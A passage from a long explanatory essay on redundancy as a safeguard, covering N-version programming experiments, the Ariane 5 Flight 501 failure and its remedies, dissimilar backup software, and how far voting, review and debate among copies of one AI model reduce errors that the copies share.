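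The gain is less impressive on closer inspection, because the published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. In a group of three, the vote fails on these inputs if at least two of the programs are among the 18. There are 4,590 groups with exactly two of the 18 (153 pairs, each combined with one of the other 30 programs) and 816 with three, for a total of 5,406. Another 46 groups contain a different pair of programs that fail together on ten inputs. Subtracting both numbers from the 17,296 possible groups leaves 11,844, which is exactly the number of groups that never failed.

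The average can then be divided between the shared fault and everything else:

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Three programs with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| From the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| From all other failures | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that the programs did not share, but only about a sixth of those they did. A single program picked at random had a 37.5% chance of containing the shared fault (18 / 48). In a random group of three, the chance that most of the programs had the fault, making the vote wrong, was still 31.3% (5,406 / 17,296). Even five programs would lower the chance only to about 27%.

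Most of the drop in average failures came from a single program. It failed on 10,469 inputs and was the only program to fail on nearly all of them, so the other two programs in any group outvoted it. Without it, the average falls from 387 failures per program to 173, and voting reduces that only to 123. The 1986 results had the same weakness, since one program caused about half of all the failures.

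Voting still helped protect against choosing a bad program. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program, and that difference matters to a buyer who cannot tell good programs from bad. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a single program chosen at random would have done as well as any vote more than half the time.

The average for the agents' programs was also lower than the 1986 students' average of about 700. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that later experiments with human programmers also had lower error rates, and suggests that the 1986 rate was high because the programmers were students. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that agents write more reliable programs than people.

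The choice of agent mattered in one case. None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed on any input, so a group containing two of them would always have outvoted the circle fault. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, Codex seems to have been a method for which these inputs were easy. But all the programs had passed the same 200 tests, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer Codex based on those results.

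## What would have saved the flight

Switching off a function the rocket did not need would have saved Flight 501, while adding a third copy of the inertial unit would not have. The possible remedies also differ in cost and in how much the engineers would have needed to know about the fault beforehand.

| Remedy | Would it have saved the flight? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A third identical unit | No | Weight and the price of the unit |
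| A range check on BH | Yes | A little processor time |
| Alignment function off at lift-off | Yes | Changing and retesting software that worked |
| Best-effort data after an exception | Yes, if the unit kept calculating attitude | Broken units become harder to recognise |
| A main computer that rejects implausible data | No | A small addition to the flight program |
| A ground test with the real trajectory | Almost certainly | Test equipment |
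| A backup with separately written software | Perhaps | A second program to write, test and maintain |

### Changes to the alignment function

A third identical unit would have run the same program on nearly the same measurements, so it would have stopped with the other two.

A range check, which stores the largest number that fits when a value is too large, would have prevented the overflow. The stored value would have been wrong for the last ten seconds of the alignment function, but harmless because the function was useless by then. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls such checks fairly standard and thinks they would have been simple to write in Ada. They would have taken some processor time, which the project was trying to save.

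Even that drawback was probably avoidable. Each step of the whole number stood for a fixed amount of BH, the constant s, so doubling s would have doubled the largest BH that fitted. By the time the alignment function ended, BH would have reached 39.5 / 29.2 = 1.35 times the old limit if it grew in proportion to the time since lift-off, or 1.83 times the limit if it grew with the square of that time. Doubling s would have been enough in both cases, but it would have made the measurement of the alignment on the pad coarser.

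Both changes require somebody to suspect BH, and the engineers who considered it had concluded that its margin of safety was large. A rule that covers every variable doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a particular one. Lions recommended that the programme verify the range of every internal variable in the flight software and identify the assumptions the code made about the values it received.

Switching off the alignment function at lift-off would have saved the flight, even if no one had known that BH could overflow. The board made this the first of its fourteen recommendations (R1) and added that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed. The instruction to stop the function would have needed testing, since it could have contained a mistake of its own. But its timing did not have to be precise, because it could have run at any point in the first 29 seconds of flight.

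Two later accidents support the general rule. In April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit because a filter with a wrong constant had reduced the measured roll rate to zero. The satellite's manufacturer had found that the filter was unnecessary, but the project kept it for "consistency", much as the Ariane programme kept the alignment function for commonality. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost the same year. Its software probably registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and later shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The lander needed landing detection, but Leveson points out that it was running before it was needed.

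Leveson also asks whether Ariane 4 should have had the quick realignment feature in the first place, since it was convenient but not essential.

### Keeping attitude data available

The board also recommended that no sensor, including the inertial unit, be allowed to stop sending "best effort data" (R3). This would have saved Flight 501 if the unit had also kept calculating attitude and velocity, which it did correctly until the processor stopped. A related recommendation (R6) was to consider confining exceptions to tasks, the separate jobs a processor works on in turn. An exception in the alignment task would then end only that task.

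A unit could also meet the recommendation in a much weaker way, by repeating its last valid figures after its processor had stopped. Without the false deviation, the main computer would not have swivelled the nozzles to their limits, but it also could not have detected any real deviation, so the rocket would probably have tipped over a little later.

Simply continuing to send data after an exception would give up the shutdown rule's protection against broken hardware. To keep that protection, the unit could mark the data it sends as suspect. The main computer would switch to the other unit if that unit's data were unmarked, and would use marked data only if it had nothing better. If a chip broke in one unit, the rocket would fly on the healthy unit. On Flight 501, both units would have marked their data, and the main computer would have kept using figures that were correct.

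A main computer that rejected implausible data would easily have caught the misread error message. If the message had implied a turn of 90 degrees within one 72-millisecond data cycle, for example, the rate would have been 1,250 degrees per second, which no launcher of this size could reach. But after rejecting the message, the computer would have had no attitude data, because both units had stopped. Le Lann's proposal to handle error messages in a separate task has the same limitation.

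Such checks are more useful when a unit keeps running and sends wrong data. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down without a command from the pilots after its inertial equipment sent brief spikes of false data, seriously injuring twelve people. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) analyses this case as part of a NASA collection of 24 software incidents, 20 of them in aerospace. In 21 of the incidents the software did something wrong, and in three it stopped producing output. The incidents are a selection of notable cases, so the proportion may not hold for software in general. But a standby pair that switches only when the active unit stops or reports a failure would not protect against the more common kind of failure in this collection.

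### A test with the real trajectory

A realistic ground test would have shown the engineers the overflow while they could still correct it. The board recommended a test facility with as much real equipment as possible and complete simulations before every mission (R2). It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements (R10).

An integrated test that ran the real software through the planned flight has a large advantage over a range check on BH, because nobody would have had to know that BH existed. Ken Garlington, an avionics software engineer, was sceptical of other claims about what would have prevented the accident but had high confidence in integrated testing. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) argued that such a test would have clearly exposed the problem even with the code unchanged and no reviews.

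Lions gave no figure for the cost of testing the unit on a turntable. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the financial impact of the failure at 288 million ECU up to the end of the launcher's qualification. A test bench for one piece of equipment is very unlikely to have cost a comparable amount.

### Would a second team have made the same mistake?

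For a separately written program, the answer depends on which parts of the failure came from the specification. Flight 501 was lost because three conditions held at once:

- The alignment function ran in flight.
- Nothing kept BH within 16 bits.
- The unit shut down after any exception.

A second team working from the same specification would have received the first and third conditions as requirements, and only the second depended on the programmers. Another team might have given BH 32 bits, which would have raised the limit by a factor of 65,536, or protected every conversion. That team's unit would then have kept running, and the main computer could have used it without a vote, because the failed unit had reported its own failure.

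The chance that independently written backup software would have saved the flight is impossible to calculate. The original programmers left three of seven risky variables unprotected, so a second team choosing three at random would have had a 3/7 (43%) chance of leaving BH, the variable that caused the failure, unprotected. But engineers don't choose at random. The first team thought BH was safe, and a second team without the Ariane 5 trajectory would have had no better reason to doubt it. The second team would probably also have had to meet the same 80% limit on processor load. On the other hand, it might not have calculated BH in the same way or stored it in such a small space.

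An experiment with reactor protection software suggests that separate teams do not always make the same mistake when a specification is incomplete. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program, and every fault that later testing found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. According to Bishop, five of these faults occurred in only one program and two occurred in two, because the programmers had interpreted the requirements differently. The instruction for Ariane's inertial units to shut down after any exception was not open to different interpretations in this way.

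The aviation software standard DO-178C is similarly cautious about dissimilar programs. The passage that Prokop reproduces warns that any work completed before the programs diverge remains a potential source of error, and that the degree of dissimilarity usually cannot be measured. Developers therefore normally use a second program as extra protection, after they have verified the software to the required level.

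### Dissimilar backups in use

The Space Shuttle's designers addressed the same problem before its first orbital flight. Four of its computers ran identical software, so a programming error could in principle disable all four at once. NASA loaded a fifth computer with a different program, the backup flight system, which could take over during ascent or descent.

A review panel had recommended a backup program for the Space Shuttle's early landing tests because it was worried about the complexity of synchronising the four main computers and because the crew had no direct manual control. Engineers first planned a program simple enough to test in every possible way. According to Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, it had about 12,000 computer words, half of them for flight control. When NASA decided to keep the backup for orbital flights,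 the program also needed navigation and guidance, and it grew to almost 100,000 words. Three organisations wrote parts of it. During the first six months of one kind of testing, the results sometimes differed so much from those expected that engineers could not tell whether both came from the same program.

The Shuttle's backup computer ran separately developed code, but it did not have its own sensors. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that a manual switch transferred the data buses, sensors and controls to it. The two programs also shared test data to save money. Chevers reports that in one test their results agreed very closely and both were wrong. The mistake would not have had a major effect on a flight, but the backup's engineers did more independent analysis afterwards.

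Another weakness of the borrowed tests was that they mostly started from normal flight conditions. The crew would switch to the backup only after a massive failure of the main software, when the Shuttle might be in a very abnormal position. Engineers therefore devised about 100 additional stress cases and combined them into 37 test runs.

Even so, a second program brings its own difficulties. A few hours before the Shuttle's first launch, a timing error in the main software kept the backup from synchronising with the main computers. Chevers says later analysis showed that the mission could have flown safely despite the error. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that no crew had ever switched to the backup. This suggests that the main software was reliable, but it doesn't show how well the backup would have worked in an emergency.

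Flight 501 had no crew and broke up a little over two seconds after the inertial units stopped, so a manual switch could not have saved it. Ariane already switched to its hot standby automatically, so a backup inertial unit running a different program would not have needed a new switching mechanism.

Bishop describes Airbus flight controls in which paired computers run different programs and one monitors the other. If their results differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of programs, takes over. This protects against an error in one program even if that program keeps running. But if both programs follow the same mistaken requirement, they may agree on the wrong result, and the comparison will not detect it.

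Canadian CANDU nuclear reactors have two different computer systems, and either can stop the reactor through its own shutdown mechanism, so they need no vote. Bishop calculated how much easier it is to protect a system that can safely stop. Suppose each program independently has a 90% chance of being free of faults. A pair that stops whenever the programs disagree is in danger only if both are faulty, and the probability of that is 0.1² = 1%. With a majority vote among three programs, the probability that at least two are faulty is 2.8%. Ariane could not use the safer method because a rocket in flight has to keep steering.

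The CANDU system varies the shutdown mechanism as well as the software. Bishop thought such functional diversity could often help more than writing another program to the same specification, because it gives some protection against mistakes in the requirements. For Ariane, this might have meant a simple backup that only calculated attitude and velocity in flight. It would not have contained BH, so it could not have repeated the overflow, even if the same people had written it.

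Leveson was more doubtful about software redundancy of any kind. Separate programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, as her own experiment with Knight showed, and the mechanism that manages them can introduce new faults. She cites a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in which every software problem during flight tests came from the part that managed the redundancy. This is a good argument for keeping the switching logic simple, but a weaker one against putting a different program in a backup unit that the rocket already carries.

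### The changes before the next flight

The board did not ask for a second, differently written program. In recommendation R6, it called for "backup capabilities" without specifying their form. In R8, it asked the programme to redefine its critical components so that the definition included failures caused by software. When ESA and CNES presented the report, ESA said the board's recommendations did not implicate the system architecture. Both agencies accepted all of them.

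de Dalmau and Gigou list the resulting changes to the inertial unit. The alignment function no longer ran in flight, and engineers removed every other function that the flight did not use. They also changed the handling of exceptions to avoid stopping the processor. If it stopped anyway, the unit would hold its outputs at the last valid values, which is the weaker form of best-effort data. The engineers also dealt with underflow, which occurs when a number is too small for its format to represent.

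Other changes affected the rest of the control system. The backup main computer would no longer shut off its processor after an anomaly. The latest point at which an automatic system could stop the countdown moved from three seconds before the main engine lit to seven seconds after, half a second before the boosters ignited. Engineers also studied whether the mission could continue in a degraded mode if both units of a duplicated pair malfunctioned, a case the earlier approach to redundancy had largely ignored.

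The test facility could now run the inertial unit's actual processor on simulated trajectories, and it had a turntable for the gyroscopes. ESA also planned overlapping tests of equipment, stages and the whole system. Overlapping tests cost more but are less likely to leave gaps like the one that let the overflow go undetected.

The industrial architect, the company responsible for the launcher's overall design, also became its "software architect". It now had to approve the specifications of software inside individual pieces of equipment and take part in the reviews.

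None of the changes that de Dalmau and Gigou describe gave the two inertial units different programs, so a fault in the attitude calculation could still have affected both. The new exception handling reduced the risk of a complete stop, but it could not correct a wrong attitude that both units calculated without raising an exception.

In September 1996 ESA and CNES aimed to launch Flight 502 in mid-April 1997, but ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) gives a later date of mid-September, to allow more work on safety margins and degraded modes. The flight lifted off on 30 October 1997. Furniss reports that the rocket rolled too strongly, which led to an early shutdown of the main engine. It left its payload in an orbit with a high point of 26,848 kilometres instead of 35,830. The rocket still reached orbit under its own guidance, so the repair to the inertial units had evidently worked.

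### Why experts disagreed about the cause

Nobody seriously disputed the overflow, but experts disagreed about which earlier mistake best explained it. Their answers led them to recommend different remedies.

The Lions board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software, and said that reviews and tests should have found them. The remedies, on this view, are better software, stricter reviews and realistic testing. The board wanted documents that justify design decisions to get the same attention as code, and wanted reviewers to examine the substance of an argument instead of confirming that somebody had checked it.

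Le Lann thought the inquiry board blamed the wrong people. He identified ten faults: three in working out what the rocket required, five in designing the computing system and two in sizing its parts. He compared the board to skin specialists who prescribe creams for blisters caused by food poisoning. As a remedy, he favoured his own rule that designers should either prove the whole system correct or diversify its units.

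Much of this disagreement is about where software design ends and system engineering begins. Someone had to give the programmers the rocket's horizontal velocity, and the board addressed its omission by asking for specifications to include trajectory data. The more important difference is that the board wanted to make the identical primary and backup units safer, while Le Lann regarded using identical units without a proof as a design fault.

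Jézéquel and Meyer called the accident a "reuse specification error". In *Put it in the contract*, they proposed Design by Contract, a method in which each part of a program states the conditions it needs to work. The conversion routine would have stated, as a precondition, that BH must not exceed a maximum. They expected reviewers to compare this condition with Ariane 5's flight and thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

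Garlington found several mistakes in the condition that Jézéquel and Meyer had published. It applied to a conversion from one whole number to another, but the failure occurred earlier, during the conversion from floating point. It set an upper limit but no lower one, although a large negative number would also have caused an overflow. It also did not explain how to calculate the maximum from the scale of the stored number. Garlington argued that a programmer who misunderstands a variable may also write the wrong condition for it.

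His stronger objection was that even a correct condition would have been of little use to reviewers who did not know Ariane 5's trajectory. The main contractor had the trajectory data, but it had taken part in the decision to leave them out of the specification, so its reviewers might not have questioned that decision. Leaving the check active in flight would not have helped either, because a violated condition raises an exception and the unit was designed to shut down after any exception.

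Jézéquel later said his paper with Meyer was "much less ambitious" than Garlington supposed, and Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, denied that using his programming language, Eiffel, would by itself have avoided the fault. This more modest claim is close to the board's complaint that the unit's specification did not state the restrictions on its use.

Ladkin (1998) considered Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken. He called the fault a requirements error, better addressed by integrated testing than by a new programming language. But he agreed that programmers should have to state the range of their data explicitly. If the language had forced them to write "No Handler" beside the conversion, safety examiners would have had something to notice, though Ladkin admitted that they might still have overlooked it.

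Leveson looked for the cause in organisations and their attitude to safety. She compared Flight 501 with four other spacecraft accidents and found complacency about software, unclear responsibility and poor communication across the five accidents as a group. Her remedies include a safety programme with real influence on design decisions and a new safety analysis whenever a project reuses software. She argued that software's good record on one rocket gives no information about its safety on another. She thought it may be better to rewrite the software if the analysis is too difficult.

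Her evidence for Ariane is thinner than for the other accidents. She notes that the board's report contains almost nothing about how the programme was organised, apart from a recommendation for clearer authority and responsibility among the partners. But her explanation fits the partners' joint decisions to leave BH unprotected and to omit the trajectory from the specification. After the inquiry, the heads of both agencies spoke of a collective failure. Furniss quoted Alain Bensoussan of CNES as saying, "We are all at fault," and ESA's Jean-Marie Luton said that somebody should have found the error.

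## Several copies of one AI model as a safeguard

After the repairs, Ariane's two inertial units still ran the same program. Developers of AI systems make a similar choice when they run several copies of one model to catch its mistakes. A second copy costs little because it needs no new design or training. Unlike the inertial units, copies of an AI model can give quite different answers to the same question.

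### Voting, review and debate

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. Given a text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, the system selects one, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls the selection. At zero, the system always takes the most probable piece. At higher settings it chooses at random, favouring more probable pieces, so the same question can lead to different answers, each of which is called a draw.

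The simplest way to use copies is to sample many answers to one question and keep the most common answer, or the average if the answers are numbers. In review, one copy writes an answer or a program and another checks it for errors. In debate, several copies answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote.

All the copies have the same weights, so they share whatever errors and gaps training left in them. This is true even if a developer varies their random sampling, prompts, context (the text a copy receives, such as an earlier conversation) and roles, such as author or critic. If the model learned the wrong boiling point for a liquid, a copy acting as critic will probably have the same wrong figure.

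### The part of an error that averaging leaves

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and a model, asked four times, gives 120, 125, 135 and 140, which average 130. If the model's answers scatter around 130, asking it a thousand more times will keep the average near 130, not bring it to 100.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, write this as a sum:

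error of one draw = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, and c is its average error on this question minus μ. Every draw on the question contains the shared error, μ + c. The remainder, u, changes from draw to draw and averages to zero.

Let A be the variance of c across questions, and B the average variance of u. If the draws on a question are independent, the average of N draws has

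mean squared error = μ² + A + B/N

More draws reduce only the last term.

Voting has the same limit, because it removes only occasional departures from the model's usual answer, which helps only if that answer is right. If a model usually picks the wrong one of two answers, adding more answers to the vote makes a wrong result more likely. The same happens in Eckhardt and Lee's probability model of separately written programs.

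### What thirty draws are worth

The share of the variance that all draws have in common is

ρ = A / (A + B)

This is also the correlation between the errors of two draws across the questions of a test. The average of N draws has a variance of (A + B) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). If the draws shared nothing, it would be (A + B)/N. The effective number of independent draws is the number that would give the same variance without any sharing:

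N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 30 draws with ρ = 0.906, this is

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.274 = 1.10

Thirty draws are then worth barely more than one. Adding more hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ:

| ρ | 3 draws | 30 draws | Unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

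The value of ρ depends on the questions as well as the model. It will be high on a test where the model's usual answer is far too high for some questions and far too low for others.

### Teams of copies on Fermi problems

The 0.906 figure comes from an experiment that Fortuna and Bertalanič published in November 2026. It used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions in teams of 2 to 30 copies. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion weights. All members of a team received the same prompt, and none saw another's answer at this stage.

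Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high or too low has an error of 1. They averaged the answers on the same scale, so the average of 100 and 10,000 is 1,000. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of individual answers were within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30% to 63% were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

On any given question, knowing that one copy's answer was above the model's average gave practically no information about whether another copy's was. But for the median model, the copies shared 90.6% of the variance in their errors. Teams of thirty copies therefore had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's at the median, and 5.4% smaller at most. If the copies' answers had scattered around the true answer to each question instead of the model's average, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

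The 1.7% is the reduction in the average size of the error, with each error capped at five orders of magnitude. It is not directly comparable with the reduction in variance, which should be about 9% for 1.10 effective draws.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. This trend explained a median of only 17% of the shared variance, and the experiment could not identify the cause of the rest.

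Debate made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. In teams of five, two rounds of reading and revising reduced the spread of the answers by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same final number on at least half of the questions. The error they shared hardly changed. A single copy's average error was 2.281 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.251 after averaging five copies and 2.233 after debate. The total reduction in error was 2.1%, and it required fifteen times as much generated text.

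Even that small gain probably did not come from the debate. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their own answers without seeing any others improved at least as much, while their answers moved further apart. A user who took agreement after a debate as a sign of reliability would be badly misled.

Because of a software error, copies in 22.5% of the teams saw a misread version of another copy's answer. Leaving those teams out did not change the result.

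Other ways of making the copies differ also had small effects. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

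Skipping one of the 28 layers of calculation in one model gave a larger improvement, about 11%. This changed every copy in the same way, so it improved the model without making the copies more diverse. The researchers tested it on only 150 questions and regard it as a candidate for further work.

The models in the experiment were small by the standards of 2026 and gave brief answers with their reasoning modes switched off. Fermi problems are only one kind of task, and perhaps an unfavourable one, because answers depend heavily on rough facts that a model either has or lacks. Results were similar on 500 questions from a school science competition. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, ρ was lower, at 0.763, and one model's teams reduced its error by 21.7%, although the median reduction was still 2.1%. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not conclude that a team of copies is always equivalent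 to a single copy.

### Why debate adds little to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In the paper's model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer and picks answers in proportion to these weights. During a debate, it reads the whole group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

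Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5. Each copy then reads the five answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for every answer it reads. On average, three answers are right, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the probability stays at 3/5. If four happen to be right, the probability rises to 7/10, and if only two are, it falls to 5/10. Debate can therefore move the group towards or away from the right answer, but on average it does neither. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

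The model leaves out what debate is supposed to contribute, because a copy in it counts answers and ignores the arguments for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The experiments mostly favour the vote. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of each of two small models on seven tests, and voting on the first answers beat the best form of debate on average:

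| Average accuracy | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate can also lower accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), it always did worse on a set of commonsense questions than a vote on the first answers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in a wrong majority are less likely to correct themselves, which is a likely reason for the drop.

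### Where votes help

Voting can work very well when the errors vary from one response to the next. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for models that write out their reasoning. They sampled 40 responses to each question from Google's PaLM-540B and kept the most common final answer. This raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

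The proposed explanation is that different correct lines of reasoning end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The right answer can then win the vote even if most of the sampled answers are wrong. On commonsense questions, voting raised the same model's accuracy only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

Choi and colleagues found a similar contrast when five copies of Qwen2.5-7B voted on answers. Voting raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0% in arithmetic, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on medical questions. Each copy can make a calculation error at a different step, but all five share the same weights, so a medical fact missing from one is presumably missing from all.

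The most striking success is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sampled answers for each move from separate copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

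If each draw is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a step fails about once in a billion times, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same value of p would produce about a thousand wrong moves.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally easy, which was not quite true, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were often wrong and tended to occur on the same steps. Most importantly, the prompt told each copy which strategy to follow, so the copies needed no knowledge that the model lacked. Their errors behaved like software faults that disappear on a second attempt.

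A vote among copies can correct fewer errors when the model is more capable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes how the model answers but not its weights. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be the same. This was true in all ten comparisons. On graduate-level science questions, the probability that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the smaller model.

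Voting still helped on a set of mathematics problems, where a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. At that rate, a model that is right 90% of the time would reach 92.5%.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question is weak evidence that the answer is right. Althoubi cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the science questions on which more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact model versions.

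*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found that repeated attempts by one model at programming tasks fail on the same difficult ones. Asking the copies to work differently may not solve this. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in competition mathematics, it did not help to give different voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Changes to the prompts moved the score by about two points at most, whereas using a larger model raised it by eight.

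### How much of a frontier model's error varies

The Fermi experiment did not include the most capable models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied several that were near the frontier in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as the open-weight Qwen3 family. They usually took at least 30 draws per question and split the error into two parts:

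error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and corresponds to the shared error, while variance is the part that changes between draws. They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". When it is 0, the model makes the same error every time, and when it is 1, the model's errors have no consistent direction.

The share of variance in the errors differed across models and tasks. It rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Difficult questions usually need longer reasoning, but that does not fully explain the result. When Hägele and colleagues split the sampled answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had the larger share. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest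 questions the share of variance stayed the same or grew with model size.

This result and Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often can both be true, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. Some of the variance in the science questions also came from the prompts, because each draw included a different set of worked examples.

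A test of averaging used 320 answers per science question from o4-mini, combined in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. If variance accounts for half of the error, a group of ten leaves 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% of the error. In the Fermi experiment, where only about 9% of the variance came from differences between draws, a group of ten would leave about 92% of the variance.

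Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because actions are often irreversible. Ten copies can vote on whether to delete a file, but if one copy has already deleted it, a vote by the other nine cannot restore it. Variation also tends to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, as Hägele and colleagues point out.

### A copy as reviewer

A reviewer can help even if most sampled answers contain the same error, provided that the error is easier to recognise than to avoid. In the simplest kind of review, a model checks its own answer in the same conversation, but this often fails for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. If a model corrected 80% of the errors in user messages and 28% of those in its own output, its "blind spot"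 would be 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could often correct the error.

This suggests giving the work to a fresh copy as somebody else's. But Tsui had inserted those errors artificially. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh context removes the blind spot, but the reviewer still has the same weights that produced the error.

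*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a reviewer improves the answers that a system accepts. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that were right before the review. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 82% are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the reviewer instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points.

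Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine tests and found that models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from reviewers of a different family. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those under review, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these models had little to gain from reviewing their own answers because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers.

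The task matters too. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as stating it.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. The errors of repeated draws from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority of three was almost no better than a single draw. This correlation describes a hidden score behind each yes-or-no verdict, so it does not fit the formula for N_eff. Li and Hai give a separate formula for the error of an unlimited number of voters:

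error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one voter, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.84, the error falls only from 20% to about 18%.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compares adding a second copy of a model with adding a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. One review by a fresh copy of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and adding a second fresh copy raised the total to 64. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85.

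The second copy therefore found 8 more errors and the other model found 29 more, but the comparison probably overstates the other model's advantage. On the 29 documents where both could be compared, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, so much of the advantage may have come from using a better reviewer. The same-model reviews also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and Song could not check their records against the model's original output.

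## Different AI models as a safeguard

A model from another developer has different weights, which may encode a fact that the first model's weights lack. In Song's experiment, a different model found more of the planted errors than a second copy of the first model did. But programs written by separate teams also differ, and they still failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models do the same, and the more accurate ones seem to do it more.

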